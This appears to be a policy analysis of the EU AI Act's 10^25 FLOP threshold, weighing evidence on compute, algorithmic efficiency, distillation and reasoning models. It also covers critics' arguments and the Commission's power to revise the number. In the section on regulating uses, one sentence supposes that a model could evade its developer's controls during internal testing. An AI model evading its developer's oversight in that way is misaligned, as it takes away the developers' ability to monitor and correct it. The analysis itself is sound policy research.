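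Two people can therefore agree completely about compute and capability and still want different thresholds. A scientist who thinks an uncontrolled AI system could kill millions will want a low threshold, because failing to flag a dangerous model would be very harmful. Someone who considers that scenario far-fetched, or expects society's defences to hold, will prefer a high one. The harm from missing a dangerous model also depends on factors that aren't in any training log, such as how many people would try to misuse the model and how well prepared their targets are.

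In practice, examinations miss some dangerous models. If they caught only half, lowering the threshold would achieve half as much, and the ratios at which the best choice changes would double to 78 and 998. Poor tests are therefore a reason for a higher threshold, and so is a shortage of staff, because an office that must examine all 550 models will examine each less carefully. Without limits like these, anyone who considered missing a dangerous model harmful enough would have to examine every model.

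An examination costs a company little if the law requires only a short notification, but a lot if it requires full testing, risk mitigation and protection against theft. For this reason, Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments could set several thresholds, each with its own duties. The Act presumes that a provider owes all of its stricter duties from the same threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A threshold low enough to give useful early notice may be too low for the full set of duties, and the presumption doesn't allow a separate threshold for each.

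In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold was at the bottom of that range. They described a threshold below the most advanced models as "a very cautious approach". If training compute has kept growing fourfold a year, those models now use about twenty times as much as they did then, and the EU's threshold fits that description without having been lowered.

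### What compute should not decide

Supporters of compute thresholds have themselves proposed limits on their use. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish compute, capability and risk thresholds and assign each a different role.

A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give a terrorist workable instructions for a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards before the company proceeds. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as ideal in principle, but nobody can yet estimate AI's risks the way engineers estimate an aircraft's. Koessler and colleagues would have companies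 decide what level of risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base most decisions on those capabilities.

They call compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk because it is one step further removed from harm than capability is. They accept it for picking out models that deserve scrutiny and for early precautions such as security, but not for deciding whether a company may go ahead with something risky, such as releasing a model. A release decision has to account for safeguards, which the operation count doesn't measure. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, slightly raises the count while lowering the risk.

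Koessler and colleagues praise the Act for using its threshold mainly as a filter. Heim and Koessler are more hesitant because the Act also requires providers above the threshold to reduce risks and secure their models. They can accept this if the code of practice ties particular safeguards to test results, and if providers whose models prove harmless can drop precautions they no longer need. The Act lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk, but only as an exception. This limit mattered little when the threshold covered three or four models. As ordinary models cross it, more providers will have good grounds to seek an exception. If exceptions are rarely granted, the threshold comes close to being the final classification that defenders of the filter wanted to avoid.

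The case for the filter also rests on a small group of writers. Koessler and Heim co-wrote one of the three works that set it out. Koessler is also an author of another, and Heim of the third. The agreement among these works shows that the position is coherent, but they are not three independent findings.

### Support for a trigger and support for 10^25

Better-known scientists have backed registering or licensing the most advanced models in general terms. In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. In passages that Pistillo and colleagues quote, they call on regulators to require registration of key information on frontier AI systems, and say of exceptionally capable future systems that governments "must be prepared to license their development". In these passages they don't mention training compute or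 specify how officials should identify the models the rules would cover.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, another co-author of the *Science* paper, had made a more specific proposal with two colleagues in July 2023. They called for national registries of large generative models above a threshold of size and capability, and gave training compute as one possible measure of size. They wanted the threshold set slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about twice the EU's threshold, so their threshold, measured in compute, would have been at least that high.

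Companies also endorsed the idea that year. OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability, or on resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing far more powerful future systems. Microsoft thought a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", though in the same document it called the measure imperfect and unlikely to last. In a survey that Jonas Schuett and colleagues published in May 2023, 98% of the experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that developers should assess risks before release and test for dangerous capabilities. This shows strong support for duties like those in the Act, but not which models they should apply to.

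Those who named a figure disagreed widely. Jason Matheny, head of the American research institute RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2023 that companies should report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26. In October 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed that governments begin with a moratorium on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Matheny's figure. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, the moratorium should have the higher threshold because it is a far harsher measure than reporting. Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold makes sense only if they consider missing a dangerous model extremely harmful. They also use compute to decide whether development may go ahead, which Koessler and colleagues reject.

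A scientist's support for some compute trigger is weak evidence that they support 10^25 FLOP, and Bengio himself backed revising the number in 2025.

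## Where compute and capability come apart

Scaling laws compare models built in similar ways. But developers keep changing their methods, and a model trained this year can match one trained two years ago with many times more compute. Critics of the threshold point to better algorithms, small models that learn from large ones, and techniques that add ability late in training or after release. All of these make compute a less reliable indicator of capability, but supporters of the threshold can answer some of these points better than others.

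### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance and ask how much less compute developers need each year to reach it. If the requirement falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years a developer can match a model that originally took C₀ operations with

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Published estimates of r run from about 3 to 60, largely because the researchers were measuring different things.

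The lowest of these estimates covers only pre-training, leaving out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and everything else that happens afterwards. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered the losses of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text datasets. They fitted a scaling law in which each passing year has the same effect as using a larger model and more data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which most writers round to 3.

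Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) made a second estimate from benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, approaching 100% on much easier benchmarks and 0% on much harder ones. To convert ability into compute, they measured how much ability rose with compute within families of models that one developer had trained by similar methods at different sizes. They counted any further gain in newer models as efficiency, which they estimated rose about sixfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across model families.

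The range is so wide because the estimate depends heavily on that slope. Suppose better methods add 0.3 points of ability in a year. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.4 points, the year's progress is equivalent to using 10^(0.3/0.4), or about 5.6, times as much compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 0.2 points, the same progress is equivalent to using 10^(0.3/0.2), or about 32, times as much. The researchers estimated the slope from 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

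Aaron Scher reached the highest estimate in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. Using an index that averages ten benchmarks, he picked a series of score levels and listed the models that had reached each level with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to each list. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold on an average weighted by his own judgment of the data.

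This method measures "catch-up", which is how quickly developers can match another developer's earlier results with less compute. Catching up is easier than leading, since the follower knows the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs. The data are also thin, and individual trend lines fell by anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter said that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, skewed the result because their developers had made up for inefficient training by using more compute. Scher removed both, which lowered the estimate from 57 to 44 but left the median at 16. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices.

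Scher's and his critic's forecasts were closer to each other than their argument suggests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year later somebody could match its index score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and his critic said 3 × 10^23. The publisher has since revised the index, so today's scores cannot be used to tell whose forecast was closer.

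The table applies the estimates to a model that took exactly 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | Benchmarks, distilled models left out | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16× | Catch-up, median | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
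| 60× | Catch-up, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last figure can't be right as a forecast, because a single H100 chip running at half its rated speed performs 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about a day, and nobody trains a model of GPT-4's class on one chip in a day. A 60-fold rate may describe a short period of imitation after a breakthrough, but it could hardly last three years.

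Researchers who have looked at all the estimates favor lower figures, without much confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, puts the rate at 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal post by one of the researchers behind the estimates of 3 and 6, offers a guess of 10 times once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Its author concedes that his own statistical method wrongly assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time, which might have inflated the rate as much as ninefold.

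Even at the slowest of these rates, 3 times a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about a twenty-seventh of that in 2026, far below the fixed threshold. Whether this defeats the presumption depends on what officials want to find. A model that only reaches the level of 2023 no longer has high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense. But if officials are worried about a particular ability, such as guiding somebody through making a pathogen, the model is still a concern even though others have moved ahead.

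### Distillation, better data and the DeepSeek models

Algorithms in the narrow sense may explain only part of these gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a million-fold gain between them. Epoch AI doubts that the modest differences in their design could account for that, and suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter those pages heavily, pay for expert-written material, and have models write text aimed at the tasks they care about.

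Distillation is the extreme case of better data. A stronger "teacher" model gives the student a probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, cites DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

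Distillation lets a developer reproduce an existing level of ability with less compute, but someone has to train the teacher model first, and the student model rarely surpasses it. A developer therefore usually can't use distillation to go beyond the best existing model.

The models DeepSeek released around the turn of 2025 are a good test of the first link because outsiders can calculate their compute. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, started from the same base. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, its experimental version, took about a fifth of the pre-training compute, so R1's total was probably around 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold, is the fairest comparison because outsiders can calculate its compute too. DeepSeek reported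 the scores below. MMLU consists of exam questions across 57 subjects, GPQA Diamond of doctoral-level science questions, and MATH-500 of competition mathematics.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.6% | 51.1% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 88.5% | 59.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 90.8% | 71.5% | 97.3% |

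DeepSeek-V3 used about a twelfth of Llama's compute, but it tied with Llama on general knowledge and clearly beat it on science and mathematics. The presumption covers Llama but not DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's best released reasoning model at the time, which scored 75.7% on the science questions.

Companies choose which benchmarks to report, and a model trained heavily on mathematics will do better on a mathematics test than in general use. Even allowing for that, these results show that ranking the models by compute put them in the wrong order. They don't show how much of the gain DeepSeek could have made by itself. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI finds the speed of the catch-up less surprising if it involved a lot of distillation. If it did, R1's capabilities came partly from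 larger training runs whose compute didn't have to be counted toward R1's total.

In Scher's data, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was also trained below the threshold, on less than 40% of 10^25 FLOP, and scored 65.9 on the benchmark index at the end of September 2025. xAI's Grok 4 had been the first model to score above 65, twelve weeks earlier, and outsiders believe it took on the order of a hundred times as much compute as the DeepSeek model.

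### Reasoning models and inference

In pre-training, small improvements require steadily more compute. Reinforcement learning on top of a good base model produced much larger gains for the same compute, at least at first. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from it, and found that the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would hardly have raised the scores. R1-Zero improved even more sharply, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

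These results support the objection to counting both kinds of operation equally, but the problem may shrink as developers use up the early gains. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning compute would overtake pre-training compute within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips. The Commission counts reinforcement learning, so a developer that relies on it heavily will also move towards the threshold.

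A model trained with less compute can still outperform one trained with more. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 probably took less training compute, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so the gap equals about a year of progress at the frontier. Epoch's researchers attributed the reversal to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training a smaller model, and they expected GPT-5's successor to use more compute again. Outside estimates put both models well above 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would have covered both, which is enough if it only has to separate leading models from the rest.

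Inference compute is harder to fit into the Act, because the people who use a model decide how much of it to spend. One way to spend it is to have the model try a task many times and keep an attempt that works. If a model solves a programming problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens on a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, all 50 attempts take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train the model. Reasoning models do something similar within a single answer by writing out long chains of steps before they reply. Scher cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which would not deter many attackers.

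Repeated sampling works only if the user can recognise a correct attempt, which is easy for code that either runs or fails but hard for a laboratory protocol. The model must also have some chance of success to begin with, because inference mostly draws out ability that the model gained in training. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, making 50 attempts raises the odds to only one in 20,000.

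In his early 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this shift's effect on regulation depends on where the inference happens. If customers run it after release, a model's ability depends on their budgets, and a rule based on training compute loses much of its purpose. If developers run it internally, for example to generate reasoning that the next model learns from, the effects are less clear and could include a new round of scaling. The Commission's guidelines cover this second case reasonably well because they count the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data, but they can't cover the first because the Act counts only compute used for training.

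In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Oxford researcher Nicholas Caputo examines who will build these models. He uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that pre-training alone can achieve. Good text is finite, and one estimate he cites puts the world's stock at 300 trillion tokens, while leading models already used about 15 trillion. In one scenario, the largest companies stall at this frontier, demand for training chips eases, other companies reach the same level, and officials must monitor dozens of firms instead of three or four. In a second, scaling resumes as companies turn compute into synthetic data or automated research, and the big firms keep their lead. Growth in training compute so far fits the second scenario better, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts it at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models.

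Caputo noted that reasoning models would fall outside Article 51 unless the meaning of "cumulative compute" was stretched, which the Commission did in its guidelines a few months later. But no reading of the term covers the tools around a model, which can improve its performance without further training. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests when it could use tools.

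### Hooker's critique

The best-known attack on compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), was published in July 2024, before any of these reasoning models. Sara Hooker, then head of the Canadian developer Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells language models, and it turned her essay into a briefing for officials, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Hooker also sought out opponents of her view, and thanks Bengio, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung for comments on her drafts.

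She argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed threshold, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Her main evidence for the first claim is that small models have beaten large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

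These comparisons use parameter counts, but the Act's threshold is set in operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore had about 22 times as many parameters as Llama but used only about five times as much compute. Llama also used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained on fewer than 400 billion tokens. Part of the trend Hooker describes therefore comes from developers training small models for longer, which a compute threshold takes into account. The remaining fivefold gap with Falcon is a real gain in efficiency. The DeepSeek results supported her conclusion much better than the evidence she had in 2024.

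Her argument about prediction has held up well. She points out that scaling laws are unreliable for particular tasks and that many of them rest on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires an expensive training run. Code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities change erratically. Regulators therefore have no sound way to set a threshold at the level of compute where a given danger begins. Neither the EU nor the US justified its threshold, and models far below both already cause harms such as toxic output and leaked personal data.

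Hooker also complained that the laws left FLOP undefined, for instance in mixture-of-experts models. The Commission's guidelines have since settled much of this for the EU, but they don't address differences between kinds of model. Hooker illustrates this problem with the Biden order's lower limit for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that limit sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the limit by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

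She proposes keeping compute but giving it less weight, in an index that combines it with other measures, including tests for whatever dangers a government names. She also wants a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to cover the top 5 to 10% of models, much as the EU's poverty line moves with median income because it is set at 60% of it. A moving threshold would suit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. But a percentile depends on which models officials count. If thousands of hobbyists registered small models, the top 5% would include more models even if the frontier hadn't changed. A percentile would also cover some models in a year when none was dangerous, and might miss dangerous models in a year when there were many. Heim and Koessler, whom she criticises, also call for research on combining compute with capability tests or numbers of users.

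*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI through chips, still bases its account of how thresholds erode on her essay.

### Models above the line that are not dangerous

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. The yearly increase is growing too, so an office with just enough capacity one year may not have enough the next.

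The Act presumes that each model above the threshold matches the most advanced in the world, and for most of them that will be false. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, in three years they will use 125 times as much compute as today's largest. Some developers will also cross the threshold because they use compute inefficiently. Others will cross it for harmless reasons. Hooker gives the example of multilingual models, which need extra compute for each language. The law would then place a heavier burden on a company for serving speakers of Estonian or Maltese as well as English.

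These models could still be dangerous. If better methods make training three times more efficient each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be equivalent to a run about 240 times larger in 2023. The resulting model could be far more capable than GPT-4 even if it is far behind the leading models. Someone who thinks GPT-4 was already close to dangerous will see little over-coverage among the 165 models, while someone worried only about the newest abilities will consider about 150 of the examinations wasted. The projection can't settle this disagreement because it counts training runs and doesn't measure what the models can do.

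### LeCun, Ng and the regulation of uses

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng want governments to regulate how people use AI, not how models are developed, so they would object to the threshold even if compute predicted capability perfectly. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when these laws were being drafted. Ng teaches at Stanford, helped found Google's deep-learning group and invests in companies that build AI products.

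In November 2023, Ng called it a mistake for President Biden's executive order to tie reporting duties to a compute threshold. He argued that computing becomes cheaper, so small companies without compliance departments would eventually cross the threshold. He preferred strict requirements, even audits, for applications such as medical software and lending. In 2024, LeCun argued similarly against SB 1047, a California bill for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and 100 million dollars to train. He objected that the bill regulated research and development, when he thought only products should be regulated. Both were commenting on American measures, but their reasoning applies equally to Article 51.

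The forecast of 165 models above the threshold suggests that Ng was right that a fixed threshold would cover more models over time. His alternative, regulating uses rather than models, works well when a harm comes from an identifiable product. If a hiring tool discriminates, an inspector can test it where it does the harm, and the training compute of the underlying model is irrelevant. The rest of the Act already regulates such uses, so the dispute is only over whether to regulate models as well.

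Rules for applications work poorly when there is no application provider to regulate. A criminal who downloads a model to write malware will not submit to an audit, and a model may evade its developer's controls during internal testing, before it has any customers. LeCun regards fears of uncontrollable AI as greatly exaggerated, so he considers this gap small and the harm that regulating models would do to open research large. Bengio and Russell think the worst outcomes fall within the gap. Better measurement of compute will not resolve this dispute, because they disagree about how much risk capable models pose.

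Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest making policy less dependent on compute by combining better compute metrics, a stronger system of evaluations, and regulation of applications or whole companies. DeepMind's parent company is subject to the rules, so its staff may have a conflict of interest in proposing this change.

### Do new dangers still appear first at high compute?

Supporters of the threshold answer most of these criticisms by pointing out that the largest developers can use better methods too. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that an efficiency gain lets more people reach an existing level of capability, but also lets those with the most compute reach a new one. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first in the largest training runs. Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written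 when GPT-4 was the reference point, added that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) offers some evidence that better algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16. A decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed for very small runs by a factor of only 20, less than chips improved over the same years, but by a factor of thousands at the frontier. If this pattern continues, efficiency gains will widen the lead of those with the most compute. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extended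 the trend to 10^23, which is still a hundredth of the threshold. They also did not test gains from better data or post-training, which matter most for recent models.

The reply works best against ordinary algorithmic progress, because followers need time to catch up. Suppose the leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower stays just below 10^25, a hundredfold gap. If the follower's methods become three times as efficient each year, it takes a little over four years to match the leader's current abilities. At six times a year it takes about two and a half years, and at 60 times a little over one. During that time, officials can learn from the leader's evaluations which abilities to look for, and designate smaller models that acquire them.

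Distillation shortens the delay, but the teacher model still comes first, and its developer probably has to notify. Another company may release the student within months, with weaker safeguards, and anyone may be able to download it. The twelve weeks between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp probably exaggerate the speed. OpenAI matched Grok 4 within about a month with roughly a fifth of the compute, which suggests that Grok 4 was inefficient. Still, if a regulator needs a year to evaluate a new ability and respond, the ability may already have spread to models the presumption doesn't cover.

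More training compute does not always make a model more capable. With reasoning training, GPT-5 surpassed a model that had used more training compute. Compute spending may still indicate which companies will develop new capabilities. Most of the companies that made the advances in reasoning also ran very large training programmes, and Epoch AI, after listing the problems with compute metrics, still expects new capabilities to arise "at the top of compute spend". This supports watching the biggest spenders more than it supports ranking their models by operation count or assuming that a new method will always come from one of them, which R1 nearly disproved.

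The reply is even weaker when the extra compute comes from inference after release. A well-funded group could take a model below the threshold, give it good tools and run it at great expense on a single task, and it might do something that nobody had asked a larger model to do. The leading models could probably do the same task with the same spending, so a thorough evaluation could reveal the danger in advance, but only if evaluators spent as much as an attacker would on every task that matters.

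Dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute, which is a reason to watch whichever models those are at any given time. But 10^25 FLOP stopped marking that group long ago, so Hooker's objection to the number still stands. The observation also doesn't solve the problem of the threshold covering too many models. Nor does it answer LeCun and Ng, because it helps regulators predict where new abilities will appear, and they deny that the law should regulate abilities.

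## Who can move the number, and in which direction

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law, and most who have asked for a change want a higher number. The Act's wording largely supports them. But a regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen, would have to lower the number as training methods improve. Three years after the political deal, the two approaches lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands.

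### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the article's thresholds and supplement its benchmarks and indicators. A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. The Commission must do this "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

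"Shall" creates a duty, but only once a change is necessary, and the Commission decides whether it is. The Act also sets no deadline. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law had required them by December 2013. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law sets no date, the Commission may decide when to adopt such measures. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have to convince the court that 10^25 was so outdated that the Commission had no choice but to change it.

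Article 51(3) does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can reach 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the leaders. But if the aim is to cover a given capability, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach that capability with less compute.

Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts named by each member state, adopts the delegated act, and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time. The delegated act takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, Parliament by a majority of all its members or the Council by a qualified majority. Either can extend that period by another three months, but neither can change the number. The AI Act gives the Commission this power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless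 Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power earlier.

Because silence counts as consent, a new threshold needs far less agreement than a new law, but it still takes time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by about half in three months and more than double in six, so a threshold set to match them on the day of adoption would already be below them when it took effect.

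The Commission probably cannot use a delegated act to replace the operation count with benchmark scores. It may "amend" the thresholds but only "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators, and the Court of Justice treated those words as two different powers in a 2016 dispute between Parliament and the Commission. Amending allows the Commission to change or delete text, while supplementing allows it only to add detail within the framework the legislators chose. Article 51(2) names both the number and the unit, "floating point operations", and replacing the unit looks like more than amending a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, follows Pistillo and colleagues in describing a narrower power to update the FLOP figures and add benchmarks. No court has ruled on whether the Commission may replace FLOP.

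The Commission could try to set the number so high that the presumption covered no models, and rely on benchmarks alone. But EU treaty law bars delegated acts from changing the essential elements of a law, and Parliament might well regard the presumption as one of them.

It is less clear whether a delegated act could replace the fixed number with a formula. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that Article 51(3) contains no formula for automatic adjustment, and cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. A delegated act that set the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run would arguably still amend a threshold. Providers would object that they could not work out their obligations from the text.

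The Commission can also move the threshold in effect by changing its guidelines on how providers count compute, and neither Parliament nor the Council votes on those guidelines. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. For the earlier example of a model with heavy reinforcement learning, that would have the same effect as raising the threshold by 50%.

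Moving the number matters because it gives officials an actual cutoff for deciding which models need evaluation. For that reason, Caputo expected it to play a larger role than the word "presumption" suggests. He also thought the Act's updating mechanisms would go some way towards making it future-proof, though that depends on the Commission using them.

### Following the frontier or holding a level of capability

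In 2023, 10^25 FLOP was just below the training compute of the most advanced models and roughly what a developer needed to build something like GPT-4. Since then the largest training runs have grown and training has become more efficient, so one threshold can no longer match both amounts.

If the threshold is to keep its distance from the most advanced models, it has to rise as fast as the largest training runs grow. At fivefold growth a year:

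10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026

If it is to keep covering models of about GPT-4's ability, it has to fall as fast as developers learn to reach that ability with less compute. At a threefold gain a year:

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026

The higher figure is 3,375 times the lower one, and the ratio grows 15-fold every year.

The Act's definition supports the rising threshold because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and under Article 51(3) thresholds are meant to "reflect the state of the art". A legal analysis, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), also starts from this comparative definition. On this reading, efficiency gains matter little, since better methods help the leading developer as much as its followers. The exception is a follower with better methods than the leader, as DeepSeek seems to have been.

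Anyone concerned with absolute danger has reason to prefer the falling threshold. Suppose that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is the first that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2029 could reach the same ability with 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold that had followed the frontier since 2023 would by then be about 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP, some 4,200 times higher, so the presumption would not cover the 2029 model even though it could give an amateur the same help.

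The reply that society adapts in the meantime is more plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, than for pathogens. Even for hacking, the time to adapt may be short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, matched the cyber capabilities closed models had reached only six to seven months earlier.

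At threefold annual gains, the falling threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP in early 2028. The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at that level, so the stricter tier would then cover practically every general-purpose model. The threshold would also cover older models by mistake, because an operation count doesn't show which year's methods the developer used. Meta trained Llama-3 8B in 2024 with about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the 2026 threshold, but that model was never close to GPT-4.

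### How certain the two rates are

The growth rate of frontier compute is uncertain, though it is usually given as four to five times a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes 4.6 times a year. Most of this growth comes from increased spending. Spending on hardware for the largest run had been tripling each year, while computing power per dollar was growing about 1.3-fold and training runs were getting about 13% longer, which together give growth of 4.4 times a year. In the median projection, a single training cluster costs 200 billion dollars by 2030. The trend can continue only as long as investors are willing to pay such sums, and Epoch AI expects it to slow after 2030 because of limits on power and chips.

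The historical growth rate also depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. But OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in the same month as Grok-3, took an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI's training compute grew only 1.8-fold a year over the same period.

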